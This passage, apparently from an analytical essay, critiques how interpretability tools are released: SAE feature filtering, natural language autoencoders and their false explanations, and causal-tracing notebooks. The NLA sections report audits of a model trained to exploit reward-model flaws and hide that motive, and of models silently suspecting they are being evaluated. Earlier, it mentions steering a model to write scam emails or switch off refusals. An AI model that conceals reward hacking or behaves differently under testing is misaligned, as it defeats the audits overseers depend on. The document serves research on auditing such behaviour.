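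Goodfire's safety argument has two weaknesses. Goodfire published no tests with it, only a commitment to develop safety evaluations as its work grew. The argument also depends on the model being weak, so a publisher releasing SAEs for a much stronger open model couldn't reuse it. That publisher would need a different argument, for example that a user could get the same effect by fine-tuning the model. The fine-tuning argument doesn't depend on the model being weak, and it also addresses the more immediate worry that steering might switch off refusals.

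### What a filter costs research

Deng and colleagues' experiments give some idea of what researchers lose. The team used harmful features to detect toxic text in 13 languages. For each language, they took 4,000 texts, half of them toxic, and picked the features that fired on a much larger share of the toxic texts than of the clean ones. They then flagged a new text as toxic if any of these features fired anywhere in it.

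In English, this simple rule achieved an F1 score above 0.90 at the best layer of both models tested. That layer was chosen using the test scores, so the figure is slightly inflated. English features transferred fairly well to Russian and French, but less well to Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. A competent filter would remove the features this detector uses, because both are meant to detect the same thing.

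The experiment also shows that hiding or deleting the labels of an otherwise complete SAE would do little to stop someone searching for harmful features. With only a tenth of the texts, the team still got about 99% of the original score.

In a second experiment, the team looked for safety-related features that existing training examples never activated, and generated new examples to activate them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 safety examples, in three different mixtures:

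| Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without targets | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated for missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Accuracy is the average of the model's success on the two kinds of request. The targeted examples raised it by about 6 points, entirely because the model refused fewer harmless requests; it also answered slightly more harmful ones. This is a real improvement for users, though the term "safety accuracy" overstates the safety benefit. Researchers could not have attempted it with an SAE that lacked the relevant features.

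Ding and colleagues took the opposite approach to Goodfire. About 14% of their training text came from BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets built around harmful requests, presumably so that their SAEs would learn features for such requests. Google drew some of the prompts for its chat SAEs from the same conversations that produced Goodfire's harmful features, and describes no filtering. Its blog post shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails to illustrate how the tools can reveal a model recognising fraud. Templeton and colleagues used a similar feature to make Claude write a scam email, so a publisher can't release a feature for detecting fraud without also releasing a means of steering the model towards it.

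### Access on request

To limit this drawback, Goodfire lets safety researchers email the company to ask for the removed features, and McGrath writes that it evaluates such requests carefully. Neither page gives criteria, a time limit or the conditions of use, so a doctoral student can't tell whether to plan a project around the full SAE. Anyone who wants to check the student's results has to apply as well.

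Such an offer also ends when the publisher loses interest. In February 2026, Goodfire noted on its research post that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The card for the 70B model refers users to that API for the feature labels. Neuronpedia had already generated its own labels automatically, which it announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, but outsiders cannot label features that Goodfire never published.

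Publishers who want to offer access on request could deposit the full SAE with a university or other institution that has written rules for sharing it. At the least, they could state on the card who qualifies and how long a decision takes.

### Whether Qwen can enforce its prohibition

Qwen relied on a warning rather than removing anything. On the card and in Deng and colleagues' report, it forbids people to use interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It also forbids generating or spreading harmful information, including pornographic, violent and discriminatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear all legal liability, and the project owner has the final say on what the statement means. Just before the warning in the report, the team acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient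 safeguards against misuse.

To enforce the rule, Qwen would have to notice the harmful text, find out who made it and show that they had used Qwen-Scope. Steering happens on the user's own computer, and the resulting text doesn't show that a feature was used to produce it. Even if Qwen identified the user and ended their authorisation, they would still have the files.

Some users will never see the rule, because Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* lists Qwen's SAEs in a software library's catalogue, and programmers can load them from there by name without opening the card. The licence, a separate document, also affects whether a paragraph headed "Caution" binds anyone.

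The prohibition will therefore mainly affect people who try to follow it, such as companies with lawyers and universities with ethics boards, and its wording is a problem for them. Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot on a Qwen model that sometimes switches to Chinese. Deng and colleagues show how to stop this by suppressing a Chinese-language feature. The card lists steering among the uses of Qwen-Scope, but read literally it also forbids this use, because the company isn't doing scientific research and is arguably interfering with the model's ability to write Chinese.

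Safety researchers face a similar doubt about whether the exception for scientific research covers generating harmful content or only interfering with capabilities. A team that steers a model towards violent text to test its safeguards might or might not qualify for the exception. Qwen could fix both problems by adding a few examples of permitted and forbidden uses, much as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for the intended-use field in 2018.

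Google neither filters its features nor lists forbidden uses, and McDougall and colleagues released the files under a licence that requires little more than credit. This probably adds only a small risk, since filters and prohibitions prevent little once the files are public. However, Google does not tell users which harmful uses it considered before the release or why it judged them acceptable. Goodfire gave its reasons in a paragraph, so readers who disagree can dispute them specifically.

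## Natural language autoencoders: releasing a tool that writes explanations

An SAE user has to search a dictionary of features and work out what their labels mean. In May 2026 Anthropic published a tool called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which instead writes a few sentences about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and they released trained versions for several open models. NLA users have more need of a warning than SAE users because a sentence about what a model suspects, unlike a numbered feature, looks as though somebody has already interpreted the activation.

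### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer takes one activation and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only this text and tries to reproduce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction close to the original.

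The team first gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to write these lists from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. They then used reinforcement learning to train the verbalizer to write explanations that lowered the reconstructor's error. A penalty kept the verbalizer's style close to that of Claude's lists.

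The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that always outputs the mean scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The pairs scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the imitation stage, and the finished pairs for Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8.

For example, suppose there are only two activations, (0.6, 0.8) for a text about coffee and (0.8, −0.6) for a text about tennis. Their mean is (0.7, 0.1), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from "a text about coffee" and (0.6, −0.8) from "a text about tennis". Each squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.5 = 0.84.

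### Why false sentences can score well

Now suppose the verbalizer writes "a text about Portugal" for the coffee text and "a text about bees" for the tennis text. The reconstructor can learn to produce (0.8, 0.6) from "Portugal" and (0.6, −0.8) from "bees". The FVE is still 0.84, although both explanations are false.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained two NLAs with Qwen2.5 7B, one in the normal way and the other from lists that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The normal one reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68. But when Claude Opus 4.8 checked their claims against the texts, it found 7.6% of the normal one's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other's.

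Training did remove falsehoods that did not help reconstruction. In another run, Zhang and Turner ended every starting explanation with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. Because it was the same in every explanation, it could not help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another. False details that vary with the text can help a good deal, so training creates no incentive to remove them.

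Most of the score may also come from the part of an explanation that describes the token at which the activation was taken, which a user can read in the text without any tool. The released versions typically write three short paragraphs, and this description is the last. *Some observations about NLA explanations* reports a test on the Gemma 3 12B version in which removing the last paragraph greatly increased the error, while removing the first two hardly changed it. Zhang and Turner trained a version on last paragraphs alone, and it still scored 0.67.

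Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from explaining what it does. For example, an explanation might be that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to identify the activation. The second half is a claim about what the state does, and a false claim in its place could score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar activation.

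### How often the details are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five prediction tasks to test whether explanations contain information that they knew should be in the activation. Scores rose with training, though sometimes only slightly (from 83% to 86% on classification for Claude Opus 4.6). They also checked whether the two models were communicating in a private code. Paraphrasing an explanation, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to use mostly the ordinary meaning of the words.

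A check on individual claims was less encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 split explanations into claims about the input text and judged each one. Zhang and Turner report that it judged 64% of claims about the text's theme to be true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. True claims recurred at neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more, but this difference was too noisy for checking claims one at a time.

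The best figures for the open versions come from Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They gave one judge model only the explanation and asked it to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. They gave a second judge model both the text and the explanation and asked whether the text supported each claim in the explanation.

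| Released version | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

An explanation can therefore be very informative and still get most of its details wrong. For a text about a singer's real name, the Qwen version correctly identified the subject as a real name but gave three different names, all false. The last column may be somewhat too strict, because a claim about what the model is about to write could be a reasonable interpretation of the activation and still have no support in the text so far.

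More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. In Zhang and Turner's normal run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. Changing the reward may help more. Lek and colleagues' alternative reward also favors explanations that narrow down the possible activations without pinpointing one, and on Gemma 3 12B it cut the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% to 60.8%. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* describes a fact-checking reward based on exact matches, tried on one model.

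All these tests concern claims about the text, which anyone can check against the text itself. There is no such record of what the model was thinking, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test claims about it. In one experiment they told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number while the system prompt showed a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model gave more odd numbers, and the effect was larger than with a random vector.

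The team took this as evidence that the explanation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state might equally represent the instructions, or a leaning towards certain outputs, and that steering would then have the same effect. I think they are right. The experiment demonstrates a control handle, in Joshi and colleagues' sense, and calling it a "belief" claims more than the experiment shows. The behaviour was also brittle, and the team could not reliably reproduce the set-up through Anthropic's public interface.

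### Suspected tests and hidden motives

Anthropic built NLAs to audit models for hidden problems before release. In one audit, an early Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations repeatedly described the user as a Russian speaker, well before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the team to look for and find training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Because the training data confirmed the guess drawn from the explanations, the conclusion didn't depend on whether their other details were accurate.

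The team also used the tool to detect when a model suspects, but does not say, that it is being tested. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a grader found signs of awareness in any explanation. The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. The share also changed as expected when the team made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

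These results show that the explanations pick up something that differs between tests and ordinary use, but it is less clear what. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass the same checks. The grader counted an explanation mentioning a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark) as a sign of awareness, but a model could recognise a question's style without concluding that it is being tested.

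The percentage also depends on how many tokens one samples. If the grader raised a false alarm on one explanation in 1,000, independently each time, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

With 200 tokens it would be about 18%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. They write that a score of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

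The third test was an auditing game. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in reward models (the programs that score a model's answers during training) and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 won if it discovered this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the summary page for the paper, reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

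That is a real gain on a hard task, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. At a 12% success rate, ten independent runs would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.88¹⁰) of finding the motive at least once, but about nine of the ten reports would miss it. In the game, a grader with the answer identifies the correct report, but an auditor of a real model would have to identify it without such a grader. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the agent found.

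### Where the warnings went

The paper is open about most of this. In its introduction, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list five limitations:

- Explanations can contain contradictions and invented details, and claims about the model's processing are hard to check.
- Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of an explanation.
- The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain.
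- Training and running an NLA are expensive. The reinforcement stage for Gemma 3 27B took 16 data-centre GPUs a day and a half.
- With enough training, the verbalizer might simply copy out the input or write text that only the reconstructor can use.

They advise reading explanations for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and confirming anything important by another method.

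Anthropic's summary page appeared on the same day under the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". It keeps the warnings about invented details and cost, shows an example of an invented quotation, and repeats the advice about themes. It also says that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way. It omits the other three limitations and the caution about percentages, even though it reports that NLAs indicate Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark. It describes NLAs as "sometimes" making false claims about the text, although most of their claims about entities and details were false.

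Šekrst and Geld contrast this page with the more careful paper, and quote press reports that NLAs reveal models' actual thoughts. The contrast is mostly fair, though the paper's abstract also refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was in an evaluation.

People who download the files may see neither page. On the Hugging Face card for the Qwen version, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, kitft describes the pair as a way to read out what an activation "means" and to measure how much of it the description captured. A user could easily take that measure as a test of accuracy. The card gives an FVE of 0.752, measured on the training set, but lists none of the five limitations. Its only caution is that the files are not useful as general-purpose language models, and readers have to follow a link to the paper for more. Lek and colleagues later found 92.6% of claims unsupported or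 contradicted for this version. Its page showed 1,912 downloads in a month.

The card for Neuronpedia's *nla-gemma3-27b-av-FP8*, a compressed copy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma version, omits even that caution. It covers file formats and memory, and the original card is kept under a different file name. Above the text, Hugging Face's ready-made code samples show users how to ask the model "Who are you?", as if it were a chatbot.

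The online demonstration repeats the warning. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) invites visitors to "analyze the model's thoughts" and includes a note on the same page that explanations may be unexpected or incorrect, with a link to the limitations. This is a better place for a warning than a separate document, because people see it while using the tool. But "can produce incorrect explanations" doesn't show how often the tool is wrong, since it would also be true of a tool that was wrong once in a hundred times.

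Neuronpedia also has an API that lets researchers' own programs request explanations. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced it, along with an example notebook, in the post *Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they promise a way to "read a model's internal thoughts in plain English". They include a section on confabulation (invented details) and ask readers to help build reliable tests. However, the only limits they mention in the passage on the API and notebook are usage limits of 120 requests an hour, each for up to 16 tokens.

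That allows 1,920 explanations an hour, and a program that collects them never loads the page with the warning. Neuronpedia could include the warning with the data, for instance by adding the measured rate of unsupported claims for that model to every reply. A notebook could print the source text beside each explanation, so that users notice when an explanation mentions a name that isn't in the text.

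| Stage | What the user is promised | Accuracy limits on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | "Explanations" of what activations encode; in places, beliefs | All five, with tests of invented details |
| Summary page | Claude's "thoughts" | Invented details, possibly also about reasoning |
| Hugging Face card | What an activation "means"; a "description" | None |
| Compressed copy | A verbalizer in a smaller format | None |
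| Demonstration | "The model's thoughts" | One line and a link |
| Post on the interface and notebook | "Internal thoughts in plain English" | Confabulation, with a pointer to the paper |

No stage after the paper gives a rate for false claims, and the explanations may spread beyond these stages. Lin and Chanin fed SAE features to the verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, which they told readers to take with "a massive block of salt". In a public dictionary, such a label would look like any other automatic label, while their warning would be in a blog post.

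### Cards for versions trained by others

Some hobbyists and small groups have written franker cards than the official one. andyx10, in *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct-NLA-L18*, reports a "content fidelity" of 0.242 and calls the output "weak, sometimes-unfaithful hints rather than ground truth". The card doesn't define the measure, so users can't compare 0.242 with kitft's 0.752. The card's table of examples is more useful, because readers can quickly see from it how much to trust the tool. For the question "What's the capital of the country containing Dallas?", the verbalizer connected "country" with Japan and Tokyo, and one of the small words before it with a method for making beer.

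anicka, in *nla-phi4-universal-av-v2*, which reads Microsoft's Phi-4, measures something close to what a user would worry about, namely how often the tool is confident and wrong. The rate was 42% for single answers. It fell to 31% when the program generated 12 descriptions, picked the best match and hedged if even that one scored poorly. anicka cautions that the levels depend on the size of the test set and that only the improvement is meaningful. The limitations section is specific too: a database question about people named Smith can yield an invented "John Doe", and descriptions from the deepest layers mostly repeat what the model was about to write anyway.

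A third card, for SL-AI's *GRaPE 2.1 Flash NLA*, contains both an overclaim and a warning. SL-AI invites users to "read GRaPE's mind" and describes the reconstructor as "Verified faithful" on the basis of a reconstruction score. (The phrase may refer only to a check that merging the files changed nothing, but few readers will take it that way.) SL-AI also warns that the tool doesn't reliably recover exact entities, but then advises users to trust explanations with a high score. In the card's table, a prompt for a haiku about an anglerfish produced an explanation about a 50-word poem by an exploding cookie, with a similarity score of 0.79 out of 1. The score was high because the explanation correctly identified a request for a whimsical poem, but a user who followed SL-AI's advice would have accepted the wrong details as well.

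### Releasing early, and the pull of fluent text

The case for releasing NLAs in May 2026 rests largely on the faults that outside researchers then found in them. Zhang and Turner used Anthropic's training code, and Lek and colleagues tested the published files. By October, outsiders had measured the rate of unsupported claims, shown that false explanations can produce almost as good a reconstruction as normal ones, and tried two remedies. Anthropic would have had less reason, and perhaps less time, to do all of this alone. It could have helped outside researchers more by also releasing its evaluation code, which Lek and colleagues had to work without.

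The tool is also useful when a second method can check its suggestions, as the Russian answers show. An auditor then loses some time on false leads but may find a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

Šekrst and Geld object that this second method is unavailable where people most want the tool. An auditor can look for bad training data, but has no independent record of whether a production model is hiding a goal. They worry that a regulator will treat an explanation as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. They also cite an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants gave fluent reasons for a choice they had not made, in wording that differed little from that of people explaining a real choice.

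The parallel shows that fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. It doesn't show that readers of NLA explanations ignore warnings; testing that would take an experiment on those readers. But a general warning is hard to apply, because someone who has read that explanations can be wrong, and then reads that a model feels it is being manipulated, has no way to tell whether that particular explanation is wrong.

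I would still have released the files, but with a different card. In May kitft could have copied the five limitations from the paper, added Anthropic's 64%, 28% and 24% figures for the Claude version, and shown one explanation with its false claims marked. Since September kitft could also have added the 92.6% figure. Instead of promising to read out what an activation "means", kitft could offer guesses about it and state that no test has established the accuracy of claims about the model's reasoning.

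## Demonstration notebooks: the case of causal tracing

Demonstration notebooks, like the one Neuronpedia released with its NLA interface, are a good way to teach a method. But someone who runs a notebook and sees the promised result has only repeated a demonstration. An experiment would also show how the author chose the prompt, layer and strength, how many runs failed, what happened in the controls, and how much the result varied between samples.

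### How a weak effect yields a good example

An author who wants a clear example will naturally try several prompts and keep one that works. Suppose a steering vector has its intended effect on only 20% of prompts. If the author tries ten, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If a method fails on four prompts out of five, an author who tries 20 prompts will nearly always find one that works and can go in the notebook. A notebook with three good examples isn't much better evidence that the method is reliable, because the same author has a 79% chance of finding three or more.

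Choosing the settings the same way makes the problem worse. Ten prompts at three layers and three strengths make 90 runs. If a run looks like a success by luck 5% of the time, the author has a 99% chance of seeing at least one apparent success from a vector that does nothing.

None of this requires dishonesty, since teachers are supposed to pick clear examples. The author can fix most of the problem by adding a sentence such as "this worked on 2 of the 10 prompts I tried". Readers can then work out that the true rate is probably between 3% and 56%. That range is wide, but a single success with no count would show only that the rate isn't zero.

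### A steering notebook, cell by cell

*Model Steering* is a public notebook for a teaching session, and its reading list includes Louapre's article on the Eiffel Tower Llama. The author left failed and unfinished cells in place, so readers can see attempts that a tidier notebook would have omitted.

| What the author steered | Saved result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with a vector made from the prompt itself | A prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city ends in "London" | Nothing about steering, because there is no unsteered answer to compare |
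| Gemma 2B, with a San Francisco feature | The "most iconic structure on Earth" changes from the Great Pyramid to the Golden Gate Bridge | Steering changed this answer at these settings |
| GPT-2, with an SAE feature | Word salad, under a note that the cell doesn't work | Nothing about the feature, which comes from layer 1 but went in at layer 8 |
| GPT-2 XL, with "Love" minus "Hate" | Two of three answers to "I hate you because" begin "I love you", with or without steering | At most a vague shift |
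| GPT-2 XL, towards talk of weddings | Three of three steered answers mention weddings, and no unsteered ones do | Steering brings up weddings after this prompt |
| GPT-2 XL, towards the Eiffel Tower being in Rome | No answer mentions Rome | No sign of the intended effect |

The Golden Gate cell looks the most impressive, but it uses only one prompt and one random seed. The prompt also asks for a famous structure, so Willison's pretzel recipe was a much harder test of the same idea.

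In the "Love" cell, whether steering appears to have an effect depends on what readers count. Judged by the opening words, it made no difference, but all three steered answers return to love after their first sentence, and none of the unsteered ones do. Someone who chooses the second measure after reading the answers is selecting a result, just as they would be if they chose a prompt for its output.

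The wedding effect is convincing, even with only three steered and three unsteered answers. If steering did nothing and three of the six happened to mention weddings, those three would all be steered ones only 1 time in 20, and GPT-2 XL would presumably rarely mention weddings after "I went up to my friend and said". It is less clear why the steering works. The vector is "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", subtracted position by position. "Weddings" is the fourth word of the first sentence and the sixth of the second, so the two don't cancel. The vector may simply insert the word, and the experiment included no control vector that could show this.

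The last three cells repeat experiments from an earlier blog post, with the layers and strengths already chosen. Readers can't tell from the notebook how many other layers and strengths were tried first.

### Whether notebooks still run

One cell of *Model Steering* contains code that steers Gemma, but its saved error message comes from an earlier version that steered GPT-2. The cells have no execution numbers, so nobody can reconstruct the order in which the author ran them. The first cell installs software without specifying versions, and the saved output already contains warnings about conflicts.

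These faults are common. For *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (2019), Pimentel, Murta and colleagues collected about 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and tried to run some 864,000 of them. About 24% finished without errors and 4% gave the same results. According to a passage from the study quoted in the blog post *1.4 Million Jupyter Notebooks* (2021), the causes were missing software, unavailable data, cells run out of order and hidden state (values left over from code that the author has since changed or deleted).

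The 4% figure is probably too low. According to a post on the Jupyter project's forum, also titled *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, the team defined "same" very strictly and ran the cells in the order the author had last run them, instead of starting from the top as a new user would.

Notebooks that accompany published biomedical papers haven't been much easier to reproduce. Researchers who re-ran them in 2023 found 15,817 Python notebooks that listed the software they needed, and they could install all of it for 10,388. Of those, 1,203 (12%) ran without errors and 879 (8%) gave identical results.

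Even a perfect re-run of a notebook only repeats the example that the author chose, so it can't show whether that example is typical. Readers learn more by changing the prompt.

### The three runs of causal tracing

Causal tracing is the best-documented case of readers overinterpreting a notebook result. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model recalls a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which copies information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) module, which processes each token separately.

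The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The program stores every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the numbers that represent the words "Space Needle". The model becomes much less likely to predict "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the program adds the same noise but overwrites one activation, at one token and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the model then computes as usual.

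The third step is a form of patching, which means copying activations from one run into another. The program repeats it for every token and layer, and each repeat fills one cell of a heat map with

effect = P(answer, restored) − P(answer, corrupted)

If "Seattle" has a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the restored run, the effect is 0.4, half of the 0.8 drop caused by the noise.

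A bright cell therefore means that restoring this one activation is enough to recover much of the answer. The model might still succeed without it, since other activations might do the same job. The heat map also describes activations on a particular prompt, whereas a claim about where a model stores a fact concerns its weights.

Meng and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts at random from those that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, rather than relying on a chosen example. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the activation at layer 15 of 48, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Restoring only the outputs of MLP modules at that token recovered 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

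Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so the researchers restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at once. A bright cell labelled "layer 17" on the MLP map therefore shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together. The researchers also published exceptions to the usual pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the first word mattered most instead of the last. In another trace, the model's answer that somebody played the piano seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

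### From tracing to editing

Meng and colleagues then tested their account by changing the model's weights with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). They treat one matrix W in an MLP module as a store that turns a key k, representing the subject, into a value that carries facts about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they look for a value v that produces "Paris" and change the matrix to

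W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to protect other facts. In a simple case C drops out. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 1) and the new value is (0, 3). The edit adds a correction of (−2, 2) for this key and nothing for the key (0, 1). A related landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the correction, so it might move towards Paris too.

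For this reason they also tested neighbouring subjects. Across 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one almost every time on the original wording and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. On neighbouring subjects it preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edits. When they tried different layers, edits around layer 18 carried over best to new wordings, and that layer was within the range that tracing had identified. They took this as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

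The code repository, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, has one notebook for tracing and another for editing. For readers who want more than a demonstration, it also includes the full evaluation, which saves a result for each of thousands of cases and lets other researchers add their own methods. On their project page, Meng and colleagues link to both notebooks above the statement that they had localised factual associations to MLP modules in the middle layers.

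Someone who works through the two notebooks in order will probably see a bright patch in the middle layers, then a successful edit there, and naturally conclude that the edit worked because tracing had found the right place. Testing that explanation required also editing facts outside the layers highlighted by tracing.

### Testing whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, answered correctly. For each fact, they ran causal tracing on the MLP modules and then edited the fact at several layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

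Causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit facts in GPT-J. If tracing finds the place to edit, edits at a given layer should work better for the facts that trace there, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the standard choice, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet edits at layer 6 had an average score of 99%.

They also calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explains:

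| Factor | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because average scores were above 96% at every layer the team tested except the last. Much of the variation is therefore probably the gap between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to predict. But the team reached the same conclusion with other measures, including success on paraphrases, and with a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and another method of localising facts.

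*Does Localization Inform Editing?* then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. It tested four editing methods on erasing a fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing results never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained. They explained the most on the task with noise, which has little practical use.

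The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Meng and colleagues compared averages. Suppose tracing locates 60 of 100 facts at layer 15 and 40 at layer 30, while edits at layer 15 succeed for all 100. Averaged over the facts, tracing and editing both point to layer 15, even though edits there also succeed for the 40 facts that tracing locates at layer 30.

### What the original claim keeps

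Hase and colleagues do not dismiss causal tracing, which helped to show that MLP modules matter at the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better when it targets that token. Tracing shows where the model's activations carry information about a fact, which they suggest is a separate question from where an edit can change the model's answer. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute.

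Part of this was already in the original paper. Meng and colleagues conjectured that a model could store any fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers. If so, there is no reason to expect a trace to single out one of them. But edits to GPT-J worked over a much wider range of layers, so the conjecture is only a partial explanation.

The restored run and the successful edit are both at the intervention level of the ladder of causal claims. The claim that the model stores the fact at the traced layer also assumes that the model normally uses the place where an intervention works, and neither notebook result establishes that.

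### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested the assumption on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had selected the 16 heads from which a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones, and steered the model towards truthfulness at those heads. With that method's own steering vectors, steering at the chosen heads worked clearly better than steering at random ones.

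The difference disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets were then often as good as the chosen 16, and both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning all the heads. They also tested 24 randomly chosen single heads and found five that worked about as well, though the classifier would have picked none of them. At that rate, a researcher who tried ten random heads would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that seems to "control truthfulness".

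This is one behaviour in one model, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, it shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless edits elsewhere fail. (A successful patch can also mislead by waking a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.)

For someone who only wants to edit facts, causal tracing is a fair way to choose a layer, but not the best one. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer of three models and found that using one fixed layer for each model and dataset usually worked almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, one of their five datasets, edits to GPT-2 XL changed the answer with 82.6% accuracy at the best fixed layer and 68.9% at the layer chosen by tracing. But tracing beat a random choice of layer, and their own faster method improved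 on tracing's overall scores for GPT-2 XL by an average of only 1.9%.

How well tracing matches editing success also depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the correlation between the two across layers for two models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. A notebook on the first model alone would make tracing look like an excellent guide to editing, and its author would have no reason to doubt that. Even the higher correlation is only across layers, as in Meng and colleagues' comparison, so it doesn't show that tracing works for individual facts.

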